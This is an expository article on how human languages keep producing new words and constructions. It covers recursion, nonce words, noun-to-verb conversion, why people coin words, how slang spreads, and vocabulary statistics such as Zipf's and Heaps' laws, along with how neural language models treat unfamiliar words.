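# Open-ended language: how machines cope with words and rules that people keep inventing

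## What is open-ended about language

Human languages are open-ended because people regularly say and write things that nobody has said before, and other people understand them. Linguists usually divide a language into a lexicon, which is the stored inventory of words and fixed phrases with their grammatical properties and meanings, and a grammar, which is the set of rules or patterns for combining words into phrases and sentences. "Open-ended" can mean that a fixed lexicon and grammar yield more sentences than anyone could list. It can also mean that the lexicon and grammar themselves keep changing, because speakers coin words, give old words new senses and extend old patterns, and some of these inventions last. Discussions of language often treat these two ideas as one, but they pose different problems for a machine that processes language. A program can solve one completely without solving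 the other at all.

### Unlimited sentences from a fixed stock

The slogan for unlimited sentences, that language must "make infinite use of finite means", comes from a book by the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt that appeared in 1836, the year after his death. A review essay in Inference credits the American linguist Noam Chomsky with reviving it. Chomsky, in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory* (1965), held that an ordinary speaker must have internalised a system of rules that fixes the meanings of "an unbounded set of sentences". What makes this possible is recursion, which means that a rule can apply to its own output. A toy grammar shows how little it takes:

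- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase is *the* followed by a noun.
- A verb phrase is a verb like *burned* followed by a noun phrase.
- A verb phrase can also be a verb like *thinks* followed by *that* and a sentence.

A grammar with four rules and seven words (*the, cook, waiter, soup, burned, thinks, that*) can build *The waiter burned the soup*. One of the rules puts a sentence inside another sentence, so the grammar can also build *The cook thinks that the waiter burned the soup*, then *The waiter thinks that the cook thinks that the waiter burned the soup*, and so on, with no longest sentence. A parser, a program that works out which rules build a given sentence, can handle all of these sentences using only those rules and words.

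According to the entry on language in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most sentences longer than six or seven words tend to be new, so speakers must compute them rather than recall them. This is one reason not to worry too much about the long dispute over whether languages are literally infinite. Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that Pirahã, an indigenous language of Brazil, has no coordination, stacked modifiers or subordinate clauses, which would remove the usual ways of making sentences longer without limit. Chomsky called him a charlatan. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language* (2020), argues that no evidence could settle the matter, because the infinity comes from the kind of grammar linguists choose to write, and most sentences in any infinite set would be too long for a human to utter. That seems right, and even a language with a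 longest sentence could still take in new words.

Another objection is to the word "creative", which Chomsky used for this ability. The *Inference* essay compares the unboundedness of language to that of the natural numbers. Sampson, in *The Linguistics Delusion*, sees this likeness as the problem, since doing sums would be creative in the same sense. He points out that people normally call an activity creative when its future products go beyond what anyone could predict from the past ones, and he thinks language is creative in that stronger sense. Humboldt may have been closer to Sampson than the slogan suggests. Bussmann, Kazzazi and Trauth note in their dictionary entry *generate* that Humboldt used the term for the historical development of language, whereas Chomsky adopted it for the listing of sentences by recursive rules.

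### A stock that changes

The toy parser cannot analyze *The waiter florped the soup*. It builds a noun phrase from *the waiter*, then looks up *florped* and finds no entry. Its rules require a verb here, but only the lexicon specifies which words are verbs, so the parser stops and returns no analysis, just as it does for *Soup the burned waiter the*. Yet it can parse a chain of fifty embedded clauses if it has entries for all the words. More recursion would not help with *florped*, because the lexicon has no entry for it.

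An English speaker does much better. Without knowing what florping is, she can tell that *florped* is a past-tense verb, that the waiter did it and that soup can be florped. The schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham made the point in 1903 with *The gostak distims the doshes*. Whoever hears this knows at least that the gostak is a distimmer of doshes. In 1937 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *Pirots karulize elatically* and added a condition that matters for machines. One can draw such inferences provided one knows that *pirots* is a plural noun, *karulize* a verb and *elatically* an adverb. English endings and word order give strong but not always decisive hints about this.

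Pullum uses these examples against generative grammars, which Chomsky introduced and which define a language as exactly the set of expressions their rules can build from a finite lexicon. He argues that if speakers had such a grammar in their heads, a sentence with an unknown word should not seem like language to them at all. He prefers to treat a grammar as a set of statements that are true or false of a sentence's structure, for example that a present-tense verb has no final *-s* when its subject is plural. No such statement mentions *karulize*, so the word cannot violate one.

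The linguist Ad Neeleman answered in 2013 that this confuses the grammar with the process of understanding. He argued that a robust parser could put an unknown form in a "temporary lexicon" and try to find a meaning for it. Pullum replies that this changes the subject from what the grammar of English is to how people cope in real time, and that the temporary lexicon is an "unimplemented speculation". Pullum has the stronger argument about the theory of grammar, but anyone building software has to decide how to handle unknown words whichever theory is right. Even on Pullum's account, *florped* fits the sentence only if it is a verb, and the software still has to infer that and then work out what the waiter did.

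### Constructions and productivity

Speakers change more than words. A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or function, and it can be a single word or an abstract sentence pattern. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many linguists would fold the traditional lexicon into one large network of constructions. On that view, *soup*, the past-tense ending *-ed* and the pattern of *The waiter burned the soup* are all constructions, and speakers can add new ones or change existing ones at any level.

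Linguists use "productivity" for different things. In *The Origin of Speech*, Hockett (1960) meant the capacity to say what nobody has said before and still be understood. He contrasted human language with gibbon calls, which form a small closed repertory. If gibbons picked up an extra call by imitating another species, he remarked, this would not make the system productive but "would merely enlarge it". His example helps show that the two kinds of open-endedness are independent. Gibbons could gain calls without gaining any new combinations, while the notation of arithmetic gives endless expressions from a fixed set of symbols. Other definitions make the distinction less clear. CARTA's *Productivity* covers both building words from roots and affixes and building sentences from words, though both use pieces that already exist.

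Linguists who study word formation use "productivity" in a narrower sense, for how readily speakers use a particular pattern to make new expressions. This sense is the useful one for asking how novelty enters a language. Some patterns are more productive than others. Trousdale and Norde (2025), in *On the relationship between linguistic creativity and change in morphological constructions*, place the English ending *-th* (as in *warmth*), which appears in a few frequent words and hardly any new ones, near the bottom of the scale and *-ness* at the top. The past-tense ending is so productive that speakers who have never come across the verb *egregiate* know that its past is *egregiated*.

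The English adjective pattern *un-…-able* is moderately open-ended. In *What is Creative to Whom and Why?*, Schmid (2025) found 424 different adjectives of this form in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. *Uncomfortable* occurred 1,327 times, while 189 others, such as *unslakeable* and *unshirkable*, occurred exactly once. A system that stores the pattern as well as individual words can analyse *unshirkable* without an entry for it, as long as it knows *shirk*.

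A rule only works while speakers stay inside its pattern. Sampson distinguishes fixed creativity, which produces further examples from a known range, from extending creativity, which enlarges the range. Schmid's example of the first is *unrouteable*, which is rare but regular. His example of the second is *unhappyable*, which he invented by putting an adjective where the pattern calls for a verb. Trousdale and Norde describe a real case, in which speakers detached *-ish* from words like *childish* and began to use it alone as a complete answer. A parser with a list of every English suffix would have had no rule for this. Schmid warns that the boundary between the two kinds of creativity is fuzzy and moves. If *unhappyable* caught on, later speakers would count it as regular.

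### New to the language, or new to the listener

*Florped* is a nonce word, one that somebody makes up for a single occasion or for an experiment. A neologism is a recently coined word, phrase or sense that has spread beyond its first users, as *covid* did in 2020. A nonce word can become a neologism. For example, *grok* began as a Martian verb in a novel by Robert Heinlein, and readers began using it in ordinary English.

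Most of the unknown words that a reader meets are probably already in use among other people. Pullum describes coming across *solenodon* (a small venomous mammal of the Caribbean) in a newspaper, then *kallikreins* a minute later, and *therianthrope* the same day. Zoologists had long known the word *solenodon*. Schmid had a similar experience with *unsexable*, which turned up once in his corpus. He had never heard it, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* did not list it, so he was inclined to class it as a new coinage. But it came from a fish-keeper's stock list, and it seems to be an ordinary word among fish-keepers for a specimen whose sex nobody can determine.

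Schmid argues that words belong to conventions, and that a convention holds within some community. He defines a convention as a mutually known regularity of behaviour that members of a community follow because they expect one another to follow it. Whether a word is new therefore depends on which community is meant.

A program can't at first tell these two cases apart, because *solenodon* and *florped* are both strings with no entry in its vocabulary. But it should handle them differently. *Solenodon* has a settled meaning, so a dictionary, a zoologist or more text can confirm or refute a guess. Only the person who said *florped* can explain it, and even they may not have had a precise meaning in mind. A program also risks treating a real word like *unsexable*, which fishkeepers use, as a typing error because its makers don't know it.

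### Four jobs

A person or program that encounters something new must detect the gap in its knowledge, guess how to fill it, correct the guess and store the result. Neeleman's sketch of the temporary lexicon covers detection, guessing and short-term storage, but not correction or the decision to move an entry into the permanent lexicon.

A new word like *florped* is easy to detect because the lookup fails. Detection is hard when the form is familiar. Hockett gives the slip of the tongue *Don't shell so loud*, from a speaker caught between *shout* and *yell*. Every word is in the dictionary, so a parser finds no gap and gives *shell* its standard meaning, "bombard". Schmid's example is *Little Anna is totally uncomfortable today*, said by a speaker who means that nobody can comfort her. A program would return the standard meaning, which is plausible but wrong, whereas the toy parser's failure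 at least shows that something is missing.

A listener who meets a new word has to guess its category, the words it can appear with, and its meaning. The ending of *florped* and its position between two noun phrases show that it is almost certainly a verb. They don't show whether the soup was spilled, oversalted or served cold. To learn that, the listener needs the surrounding conversation or a look at the table.

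Correcting a wrong guess takes further evidence, such as a second use of the word, an explanation, or a puzzled look when the listener tries the word out. The system must also have recorded that the meaning was a guess. If a program stores "florp: to spill" in the same way as "burn" and "serve", nothing marks the entry as open to revision when the program later reads that the waiter florped a steak.

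A new entry might last for one conversation, belong to one user, or go into the lexicon that everyone shares. A system that stores too little has to ask about the same word again, while one that stores too much can end up treating a slip of the tongue as a verb *shell* meaning "to shout". A good entry also covers related forms, so a system that stores *florp* as a regular verb can handle *florping* and *unflorpable* without separate entries.

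A system may detect a new word, work out its meaning or remember it without doing all three. A spelling checker detects unknown words and can store one permanently when the user clicks, but it doesn't infer what the word means. A reader may correctly guess the meaning of *solenodon* from context and forget the word by evening.

### Neural language models

Neural language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do most of this work. Given a stretch of text, a model computes the probability of each possible next piece, called a token, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Tokens come from a fixed list of whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks, so the model can process an unfamiliar word as a string of familiar fragments.

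During training, a computer runs the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, and they hold whatever the model has learned about words, grammar and the world. There is no separate lexicon where an engineer could look up *soup* or add *florp*. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data.

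A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model computes each reply from those parameters and the prompt, which contains the user's text and any earlier conversation and instructions supplied with it. A prompt that explains *florp* can therefore lead the model to use the word properly. Researchers call this in-context learning. Once the explanation is no longer in the prompt, the word is new to the model again, unless the developers train the model further or other software saves a note and puts it into a later prompt.

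A word coined after the cutoff is as unfamiliar to the model as *solenodon* was to Pullum, even if other people settled its meaning long ago. The model splits every input into tokens from its list, so its lookups never fail, and a failed lookup was how the toy parser detected that something was missing.

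## How speakers make new words and constructions

People seldom invent a word like *florp* from sounds alone. They usually build it from words their listeners already know or borrow it from another language. How the speaker made the word strongly affects how much of its meaning a listener can work out without an explanation.

### Seven sources of new words

Affixation adds a prefix or suffix to an existing word. The shortlist in Oxford University Press's *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) includes *doomerism*, from *doomer* (a very pessimistic person) and *-ism*. A first-time reader can tell that it is a noun and probably names an outlook, but not what doomers expect to go wrong. An affixed word can also have more than one meaning that fits its parts. *Post-literate*, on the same shortlist, combines "after" and "literate". In the 1940s writers often used it for people who had attained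 literacy, and now they use it for a society in which literacy is in decline.

Compounding joins two words. The dictionary publisher Collins included *ghost jobs* among its notable words for 2026, as ABC News reported in *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026). A ghost job is a job that an employer advertises with no intention of hiring anyone. The last noun in an English compound normally names the kind of thing, so a reader can infer that a ghost job is a job. But the reader can't tell from the two words alone how the job relates to ghosts. The compound could also have meant a job in a haunted house or a job writing other people's memoirs.

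Blending also puts two words together but drops part of at least one. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Heaton, 2026) defines *slopaganda*, from *slop* and *propaganda*, as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread online. Enough of *propaganda* remains for most readers to recognise it. Collins's *fricy*, for food that is fruity and spicy, keeps so little of either word that a listener might well take it for a blend of *frosty* and *icy*.

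Clipping keeps a piece of a longer word. *Rizz*, for example, probably comes from the middle of *charisma*. Abbreviation keeps only initials. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) gives examples from a forum for readers of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, where *ASOS* means *A Storm of Swords*. To most British shoppers, it means a clothes retailer. The capitals show that the letters stand for something, but only people who know the full name can tell what it is.

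Conversion moves a word into another grammatical category without changing its form. For example, the name of the American payment app Venmo is now also a verb, as in *Venmo me ten dollars*. A listener who has never heard of the app can still understand most of this sentence, including that the money goes to the speaker, because it has the same pattern as *send me ten dollars* and *lend me ten dollars*. This construction contributes more of the meaning than the new verb does.

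Borrowing takes a word from another language. The press release *Dictionary.com's 2026 Winter Word Drop Embraces Innovation, Goes Global* (2026) reports 55 direct borrowings, 40% of them from Japanese, among more than 1,500 new entries. The meaning of a borrowed word tends to be hard to guess. English speakers call very short serial dramas watched on phones *microdramas*, a word in which they can recognize "small" and "drama". The format comes from China, where it is called *duanju*, "short play". If an English writer used *duanju* instead, most readers would have only its position in the sentence to go on.

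The seventh way is to give an old word a new sense. *Slop* used to mean unappetising mush, among other things. Deseret News' *Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025 is a short, blunt one* (2025) quotes the dictionary's new definition, which covers poor digital content that people produce in quantity with AI. A reader who knows only the older sense will take *My feed is full of slop* as a general insult, which is close but misses the reference to AI.

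### Constructions that change

Speakers treat sentence patterns in much the same way. *Because* usually comes before a clause (*because it rained*) or before *of* and a noun phrase (*because of the rain*). In the early 2010s people began to write sentences like *We can see your bones because science*, and the American Dialect Society chose *because* as its word of the year for 2013. People soon used the pattern with adjectives and interjections too, as in *going home because tired*. A listener can tell from the form that science is the reason, but has to supply the explanation the speaker skipped. Speakers often skip it on purpose, as a joke about explanations nobody wants to hear in full.

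The sarcastic *much?* is harder to decode. In *Do you travel much?* the speaker is asking about amount or frequency and wants an answer. *Jealous much?* looks like a shortened question of the same kind, but the speaker has already decided that the other person is jealous and is mocking them for it. From the words alone, a listener can work out the topic and that it is some sort of question. They recognize the mockery from the tone of voice, from the situation, or from having heard phrases like *Overreact much?* before.

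### Clark and Clark on nouns used as verbs

Linguists and psychologists have studied the conversion of nouns to verbs especially closely, because it barely changes the noun's form yet the new verb can have many meanings. The classic account is *When Nouns Surface as Verbs* (1979), by the linguist Eve Clark and the psychologist Herbert Clark. They collected more than 1,300 such verbs from newspapers, novels, broadcasts and other sources, and sorted them by the noun's role in the situation. The noun is the thing somebody puts somewhere in *blanket the bed*, the place in *kennel the dog*, and the instrument in *nail the note to the door*.

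The grammar does not show which of these a speaker has in mind. *Gas the car* and *kennel the dog* have the same structure, but the gas goes into the car and the dog goes into the kennel. To dust a cake is to put dust-like sugar on it, while to dust a shelf is to take dust off. English speakers get these right because they know the verbs already, and for new verbs they need something else. The Clarks proposed that speakers and listeners follow a convention. A speaker who sincerely uses a noun as a new verb means a kind of situation (a state, event or process) that meets these conditions:

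- The speaker has good reason to believe that the listener can work out what it is.
- The listener can do so readily, on this particular occasion.
- The listener will arrive at one situation rather than several.
- The listener can do it from knowledge that is mutual between the two of them.
- The noun names one participant or element in the situation, and the verb's subject and objects name others.

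In *George managed to porch the newspaper*, George, the newspaper and the porch each have a role, and people who know that carriers throw newspapers at houses from the street will quickly work out those roles. If the speaker knows that the listener comes from a place without newspaper deliveries, the first condition fails and the speaker should choose another verb.

Mutual knowledge requires that each person know the fact, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. The Clarks illustrate this with the escape artist Harry Houdini. *My sister Houdini'd her way out of the locked closet* works for two people who mutually know about his escapes. But Houdini also exposed fraudulent mediums, and people associate his death with a blow to the stomach. If a speaker and listener mutually know these facts, one can tell the other *I would love to Houdini those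 ESP experiments*, or say that Joe *got Houdini'd in the stomach*. The verb can have as many senses as there are facts about Houdini that two people might share, so the Clarks claim that such verbs, which they call "contextuals", have indefinitely many possible senses. A pronoun like *he* has a stable sense and only its referent changes with the occasion, whereas the sense of a contextual changes.

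Ordinary nouns behave the same way. Clark's 1983 chapter *Making Sense of Nonce Sense* imagines a friend called Max who has an occasional urge to creep up on people and stroke the backs of their legs with a teapot. Another friend reports that Max has gone too far and "tried to teapot a policeman". Anyone who knows about Max understands the verb at once. A lexicographer could add that sense to the dictionary, but a different story about Max would give the verb another sense that the dictionary lacked.

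Clark and Gerrig (1983), in *Understanding old words with new meanings*, report two experiments indicating that listeners can understand a word by creating a sense for it, as well as by choosing one from a stored list.

### Can rules in the lexicon generate the senses?

Even if a dictionary cannot list every sense, it might contain rules that produce them. The linguist James McCawley proposed deriving *John nailed the note to the door* from something like "John caused a nail to hold the note on the door". Clark and Clark reply that this fails for established verbs, whose meanings have drifted, so that a pilot can land on a lake and a driver can park in a garage. The meanings of new verbs have not had time to drift, but each new situation seems to need its own rule, including one for "rub the back of the leg of with an X".

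Clark accepts that rules work for some kinds of word. *Chartreuseness* can mean the state, quality or condition of being chartreuse, or an instance of one of these, and a single rule for *-ness* yields all six senses. But he denies that rules can do this for compounds. The linguist Judith Levi had proposed that a dozen relations cover new noun-noun compounds, such as "Y that causes X" for *tear gas* and "Y that is for X" for *wine glass*. Clark's counterexample comes from another linguist, Pamela Downing. A friend of hers was asked to take the *apple-juice seat*, meaning the seat with a glass of apple juice in front of it. Levi's list allows "seat located with respect to apple juice", which is true but too vague to identify the seat.

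James Pustejovsky's theory of the generative lexicon, set out in a 1991 article and a 1995 book, gives rules more information about words. The entry for a noun records what kind of thing it is, what it consists of, what it is for, and how it comes into being. For *book*, the purpose is reading and the origin is writing. The verb *begin* needs an activity as its object, so when the object is *the book*, the grammar takes an activity from the noun's entry. *Mary began the book* can then mean "began reading" or "began writing" without a separate listing for each. The idea extends to many new verbs. If the entry for *Venmo* includes its purpose, which is sending money, the sense of *Venmo me ten dollars* follows.

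This theory has trouble with *teapotting a policeman*, since brewing tea and making pottery are both irrelevant to what Max did. It also has trouble with *porching a newspaper*, because porches are not for holding newspapers. Alex Lascarides and Ann Copestake gave an example with *enjoy*, a kind of verb Pustejovsky himself discussed: *My goat eats anything. He really enjoyed your book.* Using the entry for *book*, we would take this to mean that the goat enjoyed reading it, but the goat ate it. Lascarides and Copestake treated the senses from the lexicon as defaults that the surrounding discourse can override.

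The Clarks' convention requires that the listener can "readily compute" the meaning, but it does not specify how. It also does not explain why many of these verbs follow regular patterns. People say that they biked, jetted or sledded to New Hampshire, and each verb means going there by that vehicle. Speakers seem to rely on such patterns. In one set of experiments, they made verbs more quickly from nouns in regular categories such as vehicles than from nouns in categories such as animals, where *to fish* means trying to catch fish and *to dog* means chasing tirelessly. Readers also found the regular verbs easier to understand and agreed more about what they meant. Yet nobody says *I carred to New Hampshire*. The Clarks' explanation is that an established verb with the same meaning blocks a new one, which is plausible here because English has *drive*.

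Part of this dispute is about what counts as a sense. Clark treats "rub the leg with a teapot" and "rub the ankle with a teapot" as two senses, but by that count almost any verb has endlessly many. *Hammer* does not specify which hand is used, and nobody gives it a separate sense for each. A defender of rules could say that the lexicon supplies "do something to someone with a teapot" and that ordinary reasoning about Max does the rest. The Houdini examples are harder to answer, because escaping, exposing a fraud and punching someone are different kinds of act, and no general sense of the verb usefully covers them all. Rules that give a first guess, together with knowledge of the situation that can overrule it, seem to fit the evidence best. Using that knowledge is much harder for a machine than applying the rules, since it needs facts about Houdini and some idea of which facts the speaker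 expects it to know.

### Why people coin words

The obvious reason speakers make new words is that they have something new to talk about. Science and technology made up the largest share, 26%, of Dictionary.com's new entries in March 2026, though that may partly reflect what its editors look for. A new thing does not always get a new word. People used *slopaganda* in the 1920s for anything poorly made or thoughtless, and Heaton credits three academics with introducing the modern sense in 2025. *Microdrama* dates back to at least 1862.

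People also make new words for the sake of brevity. The linguist George Zipf observed in the 1930s that frequent words tend to be short, and attributed this to people saving effort. In 2011 Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson argued that predictability matters more than frequency. They measured a word's information content as the average of −log P(word | preceding words) over the places where it occurs, so a word that is usually easy to predict from its context scores low. Across ten languages, this predicted word length better than frequency did. But when Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths repeated the analysis in 2021 with more careful choices about which strings to count as words, frequency was the better predictor in most of the languages.

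In 2017, Jasmeen Kanwal and colleagues tested whether speakers shorten words to save effort, which correlations in an existing vocabulary cannot show. They taught people names for two objects, *zopekil* and *zopudon*, and one object came up three times as often as the other. Participants could also send the clipped form *zop*, which was quicker to transmit but fitted both names. When the task rewarded both speed and accuracy, people tended to settle on *zop* for the common object and the full name for the rare one. When it rewarded only one of these, or neither, they did not settle on this pattern. This is good evidence that people will use a clipping efficiently once they have it, but weaker evidence about why anyone coins one, because the experimenters supplied the clipping.

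Brevity cannot explain *67*, pronounced "six seven". *What does '67' mean?* (Treisman, 2025) reports that Dictionary.com made it the word of 2025 while admitting that it has no real definition. Such a word is no use for conveying information, but it can still show who is in on the joke. Collins's 2026 winner, *mogging*, does have a meaning, outshining someone, but the publisher's managing director still described it mainly as young people making the language their own. If group identity is the motive, being obscure to outsiders can be an advantage, and speakers have a reason to drop a word once their parents start using it.

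People also coin words to get past software. TikTok users write *unalive* for *kill* or *suicide* because they believe the platform's moderation system suppresses videos containing the usual words, though it is hard for them to know whether it does in any given case. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found clearer evidence of this kind of evasion on Instagram in 2016. After the company restricted tags that promoted eating disorders, users switched to misspelled versions, which grew more elaborate over time. Because these writers want people to understand the words and the software to miss them, each improvement in the software gives them a reason to coin another.

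### How new words spread or die

Most new words soon fall out of use, and counting how often people use the rest can mislead, according to Würschinger's *Social Networks of Lexical Innovation* (2021). He followed 99 English neologisms on Twitter, tracking each word's frequency over time and the network of interactions among its users. Total counts gave a rough idea of how widely a word had spread, but they did not distinguish steady use from a burst around a news event, as with the highly volatile *poppygate*. They also did not show who was using the word. *Alt-left* had a high count, but nearly all of it came from a closely connected community of like-minded people. Similarly, Heaton's figure for *slopaganda*, whose relative frequency rose by 1,300% in a year, does not on its own show how many separate groups of people use the word.

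Wang and colleagues studied how slang moves inside communities. Their study covers 3,965 slang terms in comments from 2008 to 2018 on 54 subreddits (Reddit's discussion forums) whose moderators have compiled glossaries of local slang. Much slang reuses ordinary words. On the novels forum, for example, *book!* before a character's name marks the version of the character in the books. Searching for the terms would therefore have produced many false hits, so the researchers used a small language model to detect when a comment used a term in its glossary sense. On comments labelled by hand, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 93% when it had one term and its definition to check, and 84% when it had a whole glossary.

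For each month, they drew a network linking users who had posted within two comments of each other. They then tested what predicted how many people would first use a term the following month, controlling for subreddit, month and term. Terms gained more new users when their current users connected otherwise separate parts of the network, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Terms gained fewer new users when their current users had many direct contacts.

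Individuals showed the reverse. Wang and colleagues measured the time between a person first posting near a term and first using it, and people with many direct contacts took up slang faster. At any given moment, their rate of adoption was about 21% higher for each step on the study's scale of direct contacts. People in bridging positions, who are best placed to carry a word into a new group, were about 12% slower. One explanation the researchers offer is that these people divide their time among several groups and absorb less of any one group's habits.

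The findings on meaning are less clear. Terms that appeared in a wide variety of contexts gained fewer new users the next month, though this effect faded towards zero at longer horizons. The researchers suggest that varied use makes a word hard to pin down at first. Yet individuals took up terms with more varied contexts slightly faster, while a spread over many distinct topics slowed them down. The proposed explanation is that variety helps a learner as long as the uses add up to one coherent meaning. That may be right, but it was devised after the fact, and the study is observational. In 2018, Ian Stewart and Jacob Eisenstein found a simpler pattern, also on Reddit, in which nonstandard words that occurred in more linguistic contexts grew faster and survived longer.

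The two studies measured context differently, one by the similarity of whole comments and the other by the neighbouring words. Wang and colleagues took their words from moderators' glossaries, which list a term only after it has caught on, so they were comparing successful words with one another and could learn little about why others fail. Stewart and Eisenstein included words that were falling out of use, so their study is better evidence on why words die.

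## Why no word list is ever complete

A lexicon can lack a word that people have used for centuries. Most words are rare, so a list compiled from a body of text, however large, will miss many words already in use. Vocabulary statistics give good estimates of how many words such a list misses, but much poorer estimates of how many of those words are new.

### A few common words and very many rare ones

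Linguists call a collection of text that they study a corpus. Suppose somebody lists the distinct words of a corpus by frequency, with the most common at rank 1. George Zipf, who also noticed that frequent words tend to be short, found that a word's count is roughly proportional to one over its rank:

f(r) = C / r

Here f(r) is the number of times the word at rank r occurs, and C is the count of the most common word. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

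Zipf's law is only approximate. Christopher Manning, Prabhakar Raghavan and Hinrich Schütze compared it with a large collection of Reuters news stories in the section *Zipf's law* of their information retrieval textbook (Cambridge University Press, 2008), and judged the fit usable but not particularly good. In very large corpora, word counts fall more steeply beyond a certain rank, as Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds note in *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015).

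Even so, the simple formula shows why most words on the list are rare. In a corpus of a million words, it puts the last word at about rank 84,000, with one occurrence. The words between ranks 42,000 and 84,000 should occur at least once but fewer than two times, so about half of all distinct words should occur exactly once. Linguists call such a word a hapax. Most of the grammatical constructions that programs learn from text are rare too.

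### How fast the list grows

Heaps' law relates the number of distinct words to the length of the corpus:

V = K × N^b

V is the number of distinct words and N is the number of running words, counting every repetition. K and b are constants that researchers fit to the corpus. According to the textbook's section *Heaps' law* (Cambridge University Press, 2008), K is usually between 30 and 100 and b is close to 0.5. For the Reuters stories the best fit is K = 44 and b = 0.49. This predicts 38,323 distinct words in the first 1,000,020 running words, and the actual number is 38,365. (Zipf's simple formula would have given more than twice as many.)

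The slope of this curve is the rate at which new entries turn up:

dV/dN = b × K × N^(b−1) = b × V/N

At a million words the slope is 0.49 × 38,323 / 1,000,000, or about 0.019, so about 1.9% of the next words are missing from the list. The list's coverage, the share of the text it can handle, is therefore 98.1%. If each word is an independent draw, the chance that a 20-word sentence contains no unseen word is 0.981^20, or about 68%, so nearly a third of such sentences contain at least one.

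With b near one half, it takes about four times as much text to halve the rate of unseen words. At a billion running words, the same constants give about 1.1 million distinct words and a rate of one unseen word in 1,800, or one sentence in ninety. These figures are extrapolated, since the Reuters collection has only about 100 million words. The formula sets no upper limit on vocabulary size, and Manning and his co-authors report that the vocabularies of large text collections keep growing in practice.

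### Estimating the unseen from the hapaxes

One can estimate the same rate without fitting a curve. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next word is unseen is

P(unseen) = V1 / N

where V1 is the number of hapaxes. To see why this works, take the sentence *The cook burned the soup and the waiter served the soup*. Remove its eleven words one at a time, putting each back before taking out the next, and check whether the removed word still occurs in what remains. It does for *the* and *soup*. It does not for *cook*, *burned*, *and*, *waiter* and *served*, which are the hapaxes. So five of the eleven words would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other ten, and the estimate is 5/11.

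Heaps' law gives the rate of new words as b × V/N, and Good-Turing gives it as V1/N. The two agree if V1 = b × V, so with b = 0.49, about 49% of the distinct words should be hapaxes. The share is typically around half in large corpora, and Zipf's formula gave the same answer by a rougher calculation. If hapaxes are a constant share of the vocabulary, their number should also grow as a power of the length of the text. Cook, in *Estimating vocabulary size with Heaps' law*, found this pattern in the books of the Bible.

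Both methods assume that the next words come from the same kind of text as the corpus, and the sentence calculation also assumes that words occur independently. Neither assumption is quite true. A writer who needs an unusual word often uses it several times in a few paragraphs, so unseen words cluster and probably affect fewer than a third of sentences. But a list compiled from business news will miss more than 1.9% of the words in a medical journal.

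### The same ratio for a single affix

The linguist Harald Baayen turned this estimate into a measure of productivity by applying it only to words with a particular affix. Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, defines the potential productivity of an affix as

P = V1(C) / N(C)

C is the category of words that speakers form with the affix, V1(C) is the number of hapaxes in that category, and N(C) is the number of running words in it. P estimates the chance that the next word with this affix will be new to the corpus. A word counts only for its outermost affix, so *helpfulness* counts for *-ness* but not for *-ful*.

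Baayen's main example comes from 42 million words of Dutch. The prefix *ver-*, which forms verbs, occurs in 985 different words, 274 of them hapaxes. The suffix *-ster*, which forms nouns for women who do something (*verpleegster*, "female nurse"), occurs in only 370, 161 of them hapaxes. Even so, people can easily think of new words in *-ster* but struggle to think of good ones in *ver-*. P matches that intuition, at 0.031 for *-ster* and 0.001 for *ver-*, because most occurrences of *ver-* are familiar verbs that people use repeatedly. When Baayen gave people five minutes to come up with words containing a given affix, they invented many more with *-ster* than with *ver-*.

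A pattern with a low value can still produce new words. In 2001 Baayen found *coolth* in a website's description of a building in Harare that stores the cool of the night for use the next day. The ending *-th* is the textbook example of an unproductive suffix, yet here it supplied a counterpart to *warmth*.

P also depends heavily on corpus size. It is the slope of a curve that flattens as the corpus grows, so P falls even if speakers have not changed. If the words with some affix follow Heaps' law with b = 0.5, a hundred times as many of them in the corpus will cut P to a tenth. This makes common affixes look less productive than rare ones, and part of the thirtyfold gap between *-ster* and *ver-* must come from the much larger number of *ver-* words in the corpus. Researchers therefore often compare affixes at equal numbers of running words, or use statistical models to extrapolate from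 the smaller sample. Baayen also uses an affix's share of all the hapaxes in a corpus, which estimates how much the affix contributes to the growth of the whole vocabulary. By that measure, *ver-* ranks above *-ster*.

### Rare words and new words

These formulas can all hold even if nobody invents a word. If a language had a fixed stock of ten million words, most of them very rare, a million-word sample would miss most of the stock and contain many hapaxes, and the next text would still contain unseen words. The list would fill up only in the very long run. So neither Heaps' law nor a hapax count can show that the stock itself is changing. Baayen regards models with a fixed population of words as fundamentally flawed, because studies using the *Oxford English Dictionary* find bursts of new words around 1600 and 1850. Those bursts are decent evidence that the stock changes, though dictionaries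 sample some periods more thoroughly than others.

Many unseen items are also not what most people would call words. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) used about five million books scanned by Google. They called a string of characters "common" if it made up more than one in a billion running words, and found 1,489,337 common strings for the year 2000. They removed those with digits or punctuation and had a native speaker sort a random sample of 1,000 of the rest into misspellings, names, foreign words and so on. They concluded that 31% of the common strings were not English words, which leaves about 1,022,000. Without words derived from the names of people and companies, the total is about 572,000. Some 297,000 of those, including *deletable*, were in neither the *Oxford English Dictionary* nor the unabridged Merriam-Webster.

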